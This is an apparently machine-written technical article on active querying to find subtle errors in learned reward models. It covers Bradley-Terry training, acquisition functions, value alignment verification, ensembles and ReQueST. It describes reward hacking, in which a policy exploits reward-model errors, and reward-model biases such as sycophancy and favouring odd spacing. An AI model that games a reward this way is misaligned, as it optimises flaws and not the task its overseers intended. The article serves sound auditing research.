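# Active querying for finding subtle errors in learned reward models

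## What a reward model is and what it means to query it for errors

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's path across a room, and returns a number rating how good it is. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores in place of further judgements, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the system being adjusted the policy.

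Reward models make mistakes, and a policy can learn those mistakes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that known problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted. They also found new biases linked to the order of answers and to the style of particular language models.

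Finding a reward model's errors requires a judge to provide reference verdicts. The judge can be a person, a language model, or, in simulations, a known "gold" reward. In passive evaluation, developers fix a test set beforehand and count how often the reward model and the judge disagree. In active querying, they choose each test case, or query, based on the reward model's scores and the judge's verdicts so far.

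### Training on preference pairs

Most reward models for language learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label saying which response is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe. An engineer adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, then turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

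$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss to be minimised is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82 per cent chance that a person prefers the first. If the label marks the first as preferred, the loss is about 0.20. If it marks the second, the loss is about 1.70, and training lowers the first score and raises the second.

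Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same probability and the same loss, because only the difference enters the formula. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a coding question therefore don't show which answer is better. Anyone who wants fixed scores has to add a convention, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does by requiring all scores to sum to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators look at accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour, and not read the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

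### What counts as an error

If only comparisons carry meaning, an error has to be a comparison too. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack on a reward model $R$ as successful when it produces two responses such that

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

An error is a pair of responses that the reward model ranks in the opposite order from the judge. In simulations, two similar responses sometimes met this condition by chance, so the researchers added a stricter test. The bad response had to score above the average of ordinary responses to that prompt on the reward model, and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average on the gold reward.

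A single misjudged response is a false positive if it is bad but scores too high, and a false negative if it is good but scores too low. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) requires that the response unambiguously belong to the preferred or the non-preferred class and that the reward model score it wrongly. Calling a score "too high" still requires a reference point, such as the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

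The judge can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and one may reward confidence even when the answer is false. A reward model that reproduces such a label agrees with the annotator who gave it but is wrong according to a more careful judge, so every claim of error is relative to some judge. The survey *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* sorts the failures of reward models into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. When preferences are ambiguous, it may be unclear whether there is an error.

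Some errors are easy to catch with a few hundred ordinary test pairs. A subtle error has at least one of three properties.

An error in a reward model may be rare in ordinary data. Bukharin and colleagues found that popular reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Language models seldom write that way in normal use. If an error affects one pair in 1,000, a random test set of 500 pairs has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no affected pairs.

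An error may be small in each case but systematic. Biases, which are consistent preferences for an attribute that the judge does not favour, usually take this form. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measures bias with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response meant to differ in a single attribute. The paper studies Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that then ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. On questions about political opinions, tripling the spaces between words raised the model's score by 0.41 on average in one batch, while the judge, a language model, gave the triple-spaced version a win rate of 3 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.41 amounts to a 60 per cent preference, which nobody would notice in a pair of ordinary responses that differ in dozens of ways.

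An error may also appear only under certain prompts or after optimisation. The same reward model strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides but showed no such preference over a broad mixture of prompts. That preference may be sensible, but averaging across prompts could hide a harmful one in the same way.

Optimisation matters because it can lead to reward hacking, where a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of doing the task better. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy can come to produce many responses of a kind that appeared in no test case. Standard RLHF slows this shift by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

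Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is later used on, underlies many of these failures. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward function trained on one small gridworld closely matched the true reward there. In a changed environment, it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

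*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows how good behaviour can conceal such an error. Its simulated world had two rooms, and the true reward came from staying in the inner one. The policy that gathered the training data mostly stayed there, so the data covered little of the outer room, and the learned reward contained spurious high values in places the data did not cover. This first policy did well anyway, so a developer who watched only its behaviour would have missed the error. Of the new policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward model, some did substantially better than the first, but almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero.

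### The querying loop

Active querying looks for these errors in a loop:

1. Propose candidate cases, either from a fixed pool of prompts and responses or by generating new ones.
2. Score the candidates with the reward model.
3. Rank them with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful the judge's answer is likely to be, and choose one case or a small batch.
4. Put the chosen case to the judge and record the verdict.
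5. Update the estimate of where the errors lie, and choose again until the budget runs out.

In the passive procedure, an evaluator draws, say, 500 pairs at random, collects all the verdicts, and reports the share on which the reward model and the judge disagree. The evaluator doesn't rank the pairs beforehand or use the verdicts to choose more. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) explains that choosing every case in a single step is wasteful because the first verdicts contain information about where to look next. Suppose the judge finds that a reward model has overrated an answer with an invented quotation. A passive evaluator records one error and goes on to the next random pair, while an active one can test ten more answers with invented quotations, on other subjects and in other styles, to learn whether the first error was a fluke.

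All this assumes that verdicts are the main expense. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that researchers typically treat labelling as the dominant cost and ignore the rest. That is reasonable with a human judge. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) that it is less reasonable with large models, because many schemes retrain a helper model after each new label. They avoid this retraining by building the helper once, from a small random sample.

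*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) models the querying loop as a decision process. The state is the data gathered so far and the current estimate of the reward, the action is the query, and the observation is the person's answer. The process also needs a value for each query. Ijju defines this value by how much the query helps to learn the true reward function, but someone auditing a finished reward model would define it differently.

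### Training, estimating and finding

People run this loop to train a better reward model, to estimate how often an existing one errs, or to find its errors. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) drew the same distinction for classification in general in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. Their "active search" aims to find as many members of a class as possible, and their "active surveying" aims to estimate how many members there are with the least uncertainty. They argue that the usual strategies for training an accurate model suit neither goal.

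Suppose an auditor can get one more verdict and has three candidate pairs. Pair A is an error with probability 0.95, and pair B with probability 0.5. Pair C is an error with probability only 0.3, but the pool contains a thousand near-identical pairs that are errors if and only if C is. An auditor who wants to find one more error should ask about A. Uncertainty sampling, the most popular rule for training, picks B because its probability is closest to 0.5. An auditor who wants to estimate the error rate should ask about C, because the answer also settles the thousand similar pairs.

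When more than one verdict remains, C also becomes attractive for finding errors. Garnett and colleagues consider two linked items, which are either both targets, with probability $\varepsilon$, or both non-targets, and a lone item that is a target with a higher probability $\delta$. Given two queries, a searcher who starts with the lone item expects to find $\varepsilon+\delta$ targets. One who starts with a linked item expects to find $2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\delta$, which is always more. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\delta=0.4$, the expected totals are 0.70 and 0.88. They also prove that a search which looks fewer steps ahead can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor. A bias in a reward model is a cluster of linked errors, so a search that always picks the likeliest single error may keep finding isolated mistakes and never reach the bias.

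A search that targets hard cases will find more errors than a random sample would, so the share of errors among its queries overstates the true error rate. Kossen and colleagues correct for this by drawing cases at random with known, unequal probabilities and giving less weight to those more likely to be drawn. With that correction, Berrada and colleagues typically cut the error of their estimates by 25 to 50 per cent compared with uniform random sampling, though on text-classification tasks and not on reward models.

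Much of the early literature addressed the first purpose, training, and its results apply only partly to the other two. Newer work often has the same aim. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated learner needed 958 random queries to reduce its preference error to 10 per cent, compared with 563 and 413 under two active rules. The saving is large, but it measures how fast a model improves while it is still learning, rather than how many errors an auditor would find in a finished model with the same 413 queries.

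The two purposes come closest in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a method for reward functions that people write by hand. In its example, a designer named Alice is building an agent that shops for flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She penalises price, and the agent picks a bad $6 flight. She then adds a penalty for stops, sees the agent pick the right $7 flight, and considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and nothing in her training environment reveals the omission. When the agent has new flights to choose from, it buys the cheap overnight one.

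The method shows Alice a small set of candidate reward functions and asks which is best. It chooses the set for which her answer should reveal the most about her true reward, ignoring uncertainty that comes only from noise in her answers. Here it offers one function that leads to a $6 overnight flight and another that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She would never have compared these flights unprompted, because neither is the best available, and her choice of the $8 flight shows that the penalty is missing.

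Active selection clearly beat random queries in tests with 20 queries on simulated flight shopping and a small navigation task. However, a simulated human answered the queries, and Mindermann and colleagues scored the method by how well an agent later performed in unseen environments, not by how many omissions it exposed. The method also cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

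### History

Active querying of rewards developed in robotics and reinforcement learning. Mindermann and colleagues trace it through Akrour and colleagues (2012), Daniel and colleagues (2014), and two projects from 2017. In those projects, Sadigh and colleagues chose informative comparisons between robot trajectories, and Christiano and colleagues asked people about pairs on which several reward models disagreed. According to Bukharin and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 to search for a reward model's errors by finding cases where it disagrees with human annotators, but did not build such a search. Active inverse reward design followed in 2018, and in 2019 Reddy and colleagues used a method called ReQueST to synthesise hypothetical behaviours for people to judge. Searches of large language reward models began in 2025, when Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write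 responses that such models overrate. In 2026 Wang and colleagues looked for biases that can be stated in a sentence rather than single bad responses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also looks for such biases, and keeps a candidate only if the reward model's ordering contradicts a human preference and counterfactual edits in both directions confirm the effect.

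## Choosing questions that separate the possible reward functions

Many querying schemes from robotics treat the judge's reward as one of many possible reward functions and choose the question whose answer should rule out the most of them. They are easiest to follow when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let $\Phi(\xi)$ be a list of numbers describing a behaviour $\xi$, such as a flight's price and its number of layovers. For a robot, $\xi$ is usually a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. The reward is

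$$R(\xi)=w^\top\Phi(\xi)$$

and only the weights $w$ are unknown. If the judge prefers $\xi_A$ to $\xi_B$, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi_A)-\Phi(\xi_B)\big)>0$$

This inequality splits the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary. Weights on one side are consistent with the judge's answer, which rules out the weights on the other side.

Suppose the weight on price in Alice's reward function for flights is fixed at −1 per dollar, and let $c$ be the amount she would pay to avoid an overnight leg. If she picks an $8 daytime flight over a $6 overnight one, then $-8>-6-c$, so $c$ is more than 2. If she then prefers the $6 overnight flight to a $10 daytime one, $c$ is less than 4. Her true value, 3, is within this range. Asking her to compare the overnight flight with a $6.50 daytime flight would not narrow the range, because she would choose the daytime flight for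 every remaining value of $c$.

People sometimes answer wrongly, so most schemes keep a probability for each weight vector $w$ instead of discarding any. After receiving an answer $q$ to a question $Q$, they multiply the probability of each $w$ by $P(q\mid Q,w)$, the chance that a judge with those weights would give that answer. They usually compute this chance with the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Volume removal and information gain

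Volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, picks the question that removes the most probability even if the judge gives the less helpful answer:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\ \min_q\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(q\mid Q,w)\big]$$

The average runs over the current distribution of weights. The score can't exceed one half, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. If the judge never errs, a question that scores one half will halve the set of candidates whichever answer the judge gives, so ten such questions could reduce 1,024 equally likely candidates to one.

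With a fallible judge, the rule can give its maximum score to a question whose answer carries no information. For example, if a question shows the same trajectory twice, every weight vector predicts a 50 per cent chance of each answer, so the question gets the maximum score of one half.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaces volume removal with expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG}(Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big]$$

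$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the judge will answer. The second measures how unsure the judge would be, averaged over the possible weights. For two identical trajectories, both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the weight vectors confidently predict one answer and half confidently predict the other, the first term is 1 bit, the second is close to zero, and the gain is close to 1 bit. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score. Information gain also favours questions that people find easy to answer, since the second term is large when the judge would be unsure.

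### Testing a finished reward function

Volume removal and information gain both help someone learn an unknown reward. An auditor instead starts with a finished reward function and wants to know whether it agrees with the judge's. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) studies this problem for robots. The goal is a short list of questions that works for any robot, like a driver's test. The tester puts the questions to the robot, which has its own reward function $R'$, and the human's reward function $R$ determines the correct answers.

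Requiring $R'$ to equal $R$ would be too strict, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. Brown and colleagues instead define the aligned reward set:

$$\mathrm{ARS}(R)=\{R' \mid \mathrm{OPT}(R')\subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)\}$$

$\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ is the set of all policies that are optimal under $R$. A robot is aligned if every policy that is optimal under its own reward is also optimal under the human's. Checking only that the human's optimal policy is also optimal for the robot is not enough, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere would pass. Every policy is optimal under that reward, including terrible ones.

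When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, half-spaces describe a region inside this set. Take any state $s$, an action $a$ that is optimal there under the human's reward, and an action $b$ that is not. The robot's weights $w'$ must satisfy

$$w'^\top\big(\Phi^{(s,a)}-\Phi^{(s,b)}\big)>0$$

where $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the discounted total of each feature expected from taking action $a$ and then following the human's optimal policy. The inequalities for all such combinations enclose a region with flat sides, a polytope. Brown and colleagues prove that any rational robot with weights inside it is aligned. The converse can fail, so the test may reject some aligned robots.

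Many of the inequalities are redundant. If the test already requires $c>2$, also requiring $c>1$ adds nothing. Brown and colleagues remove one inequality at a time and use linear programming, a standard way of optimising under linear constraints, to check whether the others imply it. If they do, the inequality stays out. The remaining inequalities describe the same polytope, so the test needs far fewer questions.

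Their Theorem 1 shows that efficient, exact verification is possible with four kinds of access to the robot:

| What the tester can ask for | How the tester uses it | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | Check them against the inequalities | One |
| The robot's reward in chosen states | Solve linear equations for the weights, then check them | At most $k$, for $k$ features |
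| The long-run reward the robot expects from states and actions | Work back to the rewards, then to the weights | At most $k(d+1)$, where $d$ is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| The robot's preferences between trajectories | Compare each answer with the human's | A number that grows logarithmically with the accuracy required |

Someone auditing a language reward model has something like the second and fourth kinds of access, because they can get a score for any text. Preferences are safer to use than raw scores, which contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A tester who knows nothing about a robot and can only watch it act can't verify exact alignment with any finite number of observations, because a robot that acts at random may happen to choose well every time.

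The theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise its own reward, and that its reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same features. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, but argue that it is less restrictive than it looks because the features can be those that feed a neural network's final linear layer. Many language reward models have roughly this form. But the judge's reward would also have to be a weighted sum of those features.

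Subtle errors are likely to break this assumption. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured triple spaces between words. If the tester's list of features doesn't include spacing, none of the inequalities covers it, and a model with this bias can pass the test. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* simulated people using assistive robots and found that leaving out features that mattered to the user sharply increased the learned model's errors, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm.

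The tests can be very short. In one small gridworld, the human's reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and the other that it preferred ordinary cells to water. Brown and colleagues also gave their tests to misaligned robots in random gridworlds. No misaligned robot passed the tests based on reward weights or preferences, but some passed the tests based only on which action the robot would take in selected states.

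A human who can't write down a reward function must first reveal it by answering questions. For a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues chose questions by information gain, collected the answers, and removed the redundant questions. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them kept only 6 of 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers added little accuracy. The 6-question test still depended on all 100 answers, so it saves effort when the tester reuses it on many robots. The researchers decided which reward functions were truly aligned by checking them on more than 1,000 questions from the same elicitation procedure. They would have labeled a reward function aligned if none of those questions exposed its errors.

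In a pilot that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 per cent on a set of reward functions chosen to be roughly half aligned, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The researchers labelled a reward function as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They admit that this method ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches, and McKinney and colleagues found spurious high rewards in such states.

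The pilot also showed that a test can be too strict. To tolerate small disagreements, Brown and colleagues dropped questions whose two trajectories differed in estimated reward by less than a threshold $\varepsilon$. As they raised the threshold, the test first stopped rejecting aligned reward functions and then began to accept misaligned ones. When they generated questions at random, almost no reward function passed. Many of these questions compared two mediocre trajectories, which a robot can rank wrongly without harm if it never takes either.

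Verifying a reward function can take far fewer queries than learning it. Brown and colleagues prove this for a tester who can design the robot's environment and see its whole policy. Suppose the human's reward for a state is 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The robot can stay in that state or take a gamble that moves it to either the best state or the worst. If it stays when the chance of reaching the best state is 0.55 and gambles when the chance is 0.65, its own reward for the state lies between those numbers. Two environments, one with the lower chance in every state and one with the higher chance, test all the states together. In a similar setting, the number of queries needed to learn an unknown reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The tester avoids that search but must already know the human's reward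 for every state.

### Ensembles for neural reward models

The individual weights of a neural reward model mean nothing on their own, and there are far too many of them to map the region of weight values that fits the data. A 2026 statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that approximate the network locally with a simpler model so that they can use formulas from classical experimental design. According to the survey, researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

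A more common solution is to train several reward models and treat this ensemble as a sample of the reward functions that the data allow. If member $k$ of $K$ gives response A a probability $p_k$ of being preferred, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, the expected information gain is approximately

$$\mathrm{IG}\approx H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The table applies this to three preference pairs and an ensemble of four.

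| Probabilities that A is preferred | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the members (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The first pair is worth asking the judge about because the members make confident but contradictory predictions. On the second pair, all four members give each option about a 50% chance of being preferred, so the judge's answer would be mostly noise. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the two pairs because it uses only the average prediction.

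If the judge prefers B in the third pair, all four members are confidently wrong, and a policy trained on any of them would learn the mistake. Yet the expected gain from querying this pair is zero, so the scheme never queries it while any disagreement remains elsewhere. Shared errors like this are likely when the training labels are at fault. If annotators favoured long answers, every model trained on their labels will tend to favour them too. Ensemble disagreement can show where the data are thin, but not where they are misleading. ReQueST has the same limit where it relies on ensemble disagreement.

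Disagreement has a mixed record even for finding where data is thin. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) reports that active selection in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games helped on some tasks and made no difference or did harm on others. In separate experiments, Clarke found that the outcome depended on how many preferences the task required to learn a good reward model and how often the agent produced informative behaviour in it.

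*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) applied the idea to text, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and a language model with 417 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human label for the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One version picked the comparison on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, another used uncertainty sampling, and a third followed the scores of a randomly chosen ensemble member. None did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

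To find out why, Gleave and Irving built a simulated judge by training a model on the full dataset. They trained ensembles on part of the data, using labels drawn from the judge's predictions, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and actual error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

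Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. Each began as a copy of the same pre-trained language model, with a new final layer and a differently weighted sample of the comparisons, and training changed it only slightly. Staying close to the pre-trained model lets a reward model learn from little data, but it also makes the ensemble less varied. Gleave and Irving suggest pre-training several distinct models, or using ensembles with thousands of members.

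Their evidence comes from a single task, summarisation, in which the available comparisons may all have been about equally informative. The algorithm could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and it might have learned more from new pairs written for the purpose.

Recent designs need less compute for large ensembles but don't make the members more independent. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes one pre-trained language model and trains several small networks on its output. The average of their scores is the reward $r$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, which gives a range from $r-\beta\sigma$ to $r+\beta\sigma$ for a chosen constant $\beta$. Gleave and Irving adjusted the whole network for each member, but these members differ only in the small networks, so if the frozen model fails to represent some quality of a response, they will all miss it.

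*RewardUQ* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing such methods. Under this framework, a reward model should give upper and lower bounds for each score, predict preferences accurately, and be well calibrated, so that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough for an auditor, because Gleave and Irving's ensembles were well calibrated on average, yet their disagreement was a poor guide to which particular pairs they had got wrong.

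The gap also matters for systems that consult a better judge when the reward model is uncertain, the approach named in the title of *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025). These systems don't send the better judge the cases where the reward model is confident but wrong.

Tests of active selection on newer language models have given conflicting results. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. From a pool of more than a million examples, the researchers took 256,000 that their active method had selected and 256,000 at random, and had the same annotator label any that lacked labels. Further training on the selected examples produced significantly better results on the ProcessBench benchmark than further training on the random ones. The training loss was also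 consistently about 0.05 higher on the selected examples, which is indirect evidence that the method picked cases the model tended to get wrong, although noisy labels would raise the loss too.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection. It tested online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using new responses that the model generates throughout training. The active method picked prompts by entropy and then filtered the response pairs by the difference in their rewards. The experiments covered one active method, two datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models or other selection rules. Both studies measure improvement in training, not the number of errors found.

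### Counting only the differences that affect behaviour

Even with better uncertainty estimates, a method would still have to choose which uncertainties to ask about. Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, so it can lead to as many questions about a weight that affects only a few behaviours as about one that affects nearly all of them.

Wilde and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy in 2020, based on maximum regret. Their method takes pairs of plausible reward functions and finds the best trajectory under each function. It then asks the judge to choose between the two trajectories from the pair where mistaking one reward function for the other would lose the most reward. This finds the best trajectory sooner than choosing questions by information gain, but it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function, which often takes too much computation.

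Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the user define which differences matter. The user supplies a function $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ that is high when two reward functions are alike in the relevant sense, for example because they rank a chosen set of behaviours in the same order. The method picks the question after which the remaining candidates should be most alike:

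$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q\mid Q,w'')\big]}$$

For each possible answer, the numerator averages the similarity of pairs of candidates, counting a pair more heavily when both candidates predict that answer. The denominator is the overall probability of the answer. All the averages use the distribution of weights from before the question, so the computer doesn't need to compute a new distribution for each question it considers.

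Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions. On the responses that a deployed policy will write, the first two give identical rankings, as do the last two, but the two pairs disagree. Let $f$ be 1 for two reward functions that rank these responses identically and 0 otherwise. Question X concerns text that the policy will never write, and its answer separates the first and third reward functions from the second and fourth. Question Y separates the first two from the last two. If the judge never errs, each question yields 1 bit of information. The formula gives X a score of 0.5, which is the average similarity before any question, and gives Y a score of 1.

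Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their formula. They compared their method with information gain on artificial data, a simulated robot arm feeding a patient, and text, and report improvements of up to 85 per cent in learning rewards that transfer to new settings. In the text experiment, the learner asked about comments from a veterinary Reddit forum and then judged comments from a philosophy forum. Each reward was a weighted sum of measures such as sentiment, readability and relevance. The comments were real, but the experiment used 50 randomly generated weight vectors instead of human judges. Two versions of the new method beat information gain in this experiment. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to deep neural networks for future work, so this evidence doesn't cover modern language reward models.

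An auditor who chooses $f$ is in effect predicting what the policy will do. If the comparison set contains only ordinary responses, the formula may assign no value to exposing a flaw that appears only in unusual ones, even though optimisation can later push a policy towards those unusual responses.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* approaches the problem from a different direction with a rule called boundary lookahead. The rule first collects a set $Z$ of behaviours for which the learner can't yet predict whether the user would prefer them to the most recent one. For each candidate query $\tau$, it then imagines the possible outcomes and answers, updates the model after each, and measures how much uncertainty would remain across the whole set:

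$$a(\tau)=U_t(Z)-\mathbb{E}\big[U_{t+1}(Z)\big]$$

$U_t(Z)$ is the average information still to be gained from the behaviours in $Z$ at step $t$. A query scores well if its answer would help settle many undecided comparisons. Ordinary information gain measures only how much the answer would reveal about the reward function, even if the uncertainty it resolves affects few other cases.

The simulation used 30 artificial users of assistive robots. Overall, information gain needed fewer queries than random selection, and boundary lookahead needed fewer still. On the easiest test pairs, where the user's true rewards for the two outcomes were far apart, information gain did worse than random selection, while boundary lookahead kept its advantage. Information gain also did worse than random selection at the largest number of outcome features tested. The researchers attribute this to information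 gain choosing queries in regions with little data, where extrapolations contradict one another but the answers help little elsewhere.

The result on easy pairs matters for audits because a reward model that misranks two responses of very different quality has made a serious error. But part of boundary lookahead's advantage may not carry over to text. The simulated learner also used its queries to discover what outcome each robot setting would produce, while someone auditing a language reward model can read the response before asking about it.

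Another way to concentrate on relevant behaviour is on-policy query selection, in which the current policy writes the responses and the judge compares pairs of them. *PILAF* (2025) explains that as a language model changes during training, preference data generated beforehand match its behaviour less and less well. Developers therefore often alternate between generating new responses, collecting preferences and training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the small gain from further selection to the richness of these on-policy responses and to the strong abilities that the models had acquired before preference training.

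That explanation applies to training on typical responses. A random batch of on-policy responses can still miss a rare error, just as a random test set can. The current policy may also avoid the places where the reward model is wrong, as the first policy mostly did in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world. Queries about the later policies that failed there would have been more likely to expose the error.

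## Constructing hypothetical behaviours for a person to judge

An auditor can construct behaviour that reveals an error directly, instead of waiting for later policies to expose it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". A program composes an imaginary trajectory, a person labels it, and the reward model learns from the labels. The person can therefore judge an event such as a car leaving the road without it having to happen.

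ReQueST is a method for training a reward model safely. It also works as a search for errors, because it uses the current reward model's scores to help choose which trajectories to generate.

### How ReQueST builds a query

The trajectories come from a generative model with two parts. One gives the probability of each starting state $s_0$. The other, a dynamics model, gives the probability of the next state when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Together they assign a probability to any trajectory $\tau$:

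$$\log p(\tau)=\log p(s_0)+\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The dynamics model learns from recorded behaviour, which can come from any policy. When the states are images, an encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, the dynamics model predicts the next list, and a decoder turns that prediction into a picture for a person to view.

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict these labels, and the predicted reward is an average over the three classes:

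$$\hat r=\sum_{c} R_c\,\bar p(c)$$

Here $\bar p(c)$ is the ensemble's average probability for class $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed reward for that class. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, rebuilt ReQueST with four networks and rewards of 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. With these rewards, a step with average probabilities of 90 per cent for unsafe and 10 per cent for good gets $10\times0.1-0.9=0.1$, slightly more than a neutral step. A classifier can therefore assign a high probability to the right class and still produce a reward with the wrong sign.

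ReQueST has four acquisition functions, each of which searches for a different kind of trajectory.

| The search looks for | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| The highest uncertainty, measured by how far the networks' predictions differ | Errors where labels are scarce and the networks extrapolate in different ways |
| The highest predicted reward | False positives, especially those that a policy would learn to exploit |
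| The lowest predicted reward | False negatives; these queries also supply examples of unsafe states, which ordinary behaviour seldom contains |
| Novelty, measured by distance from the trajectories already labelled | Errors in unexplored regions, even where all the networks agree |

Novelty partly makes up for the blind spot of ensemble disagreement, but it does not use the reward model's scores, so many of its queries may only confirm that the reward model was right. The two searches for extreme rewards expose an error only if it is large enough to push a trajectory to the top or bottom of the scale, which a bias that adds a little reward to mediocre trajectories would seldom do.

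For each acquisition function $J$, the program looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

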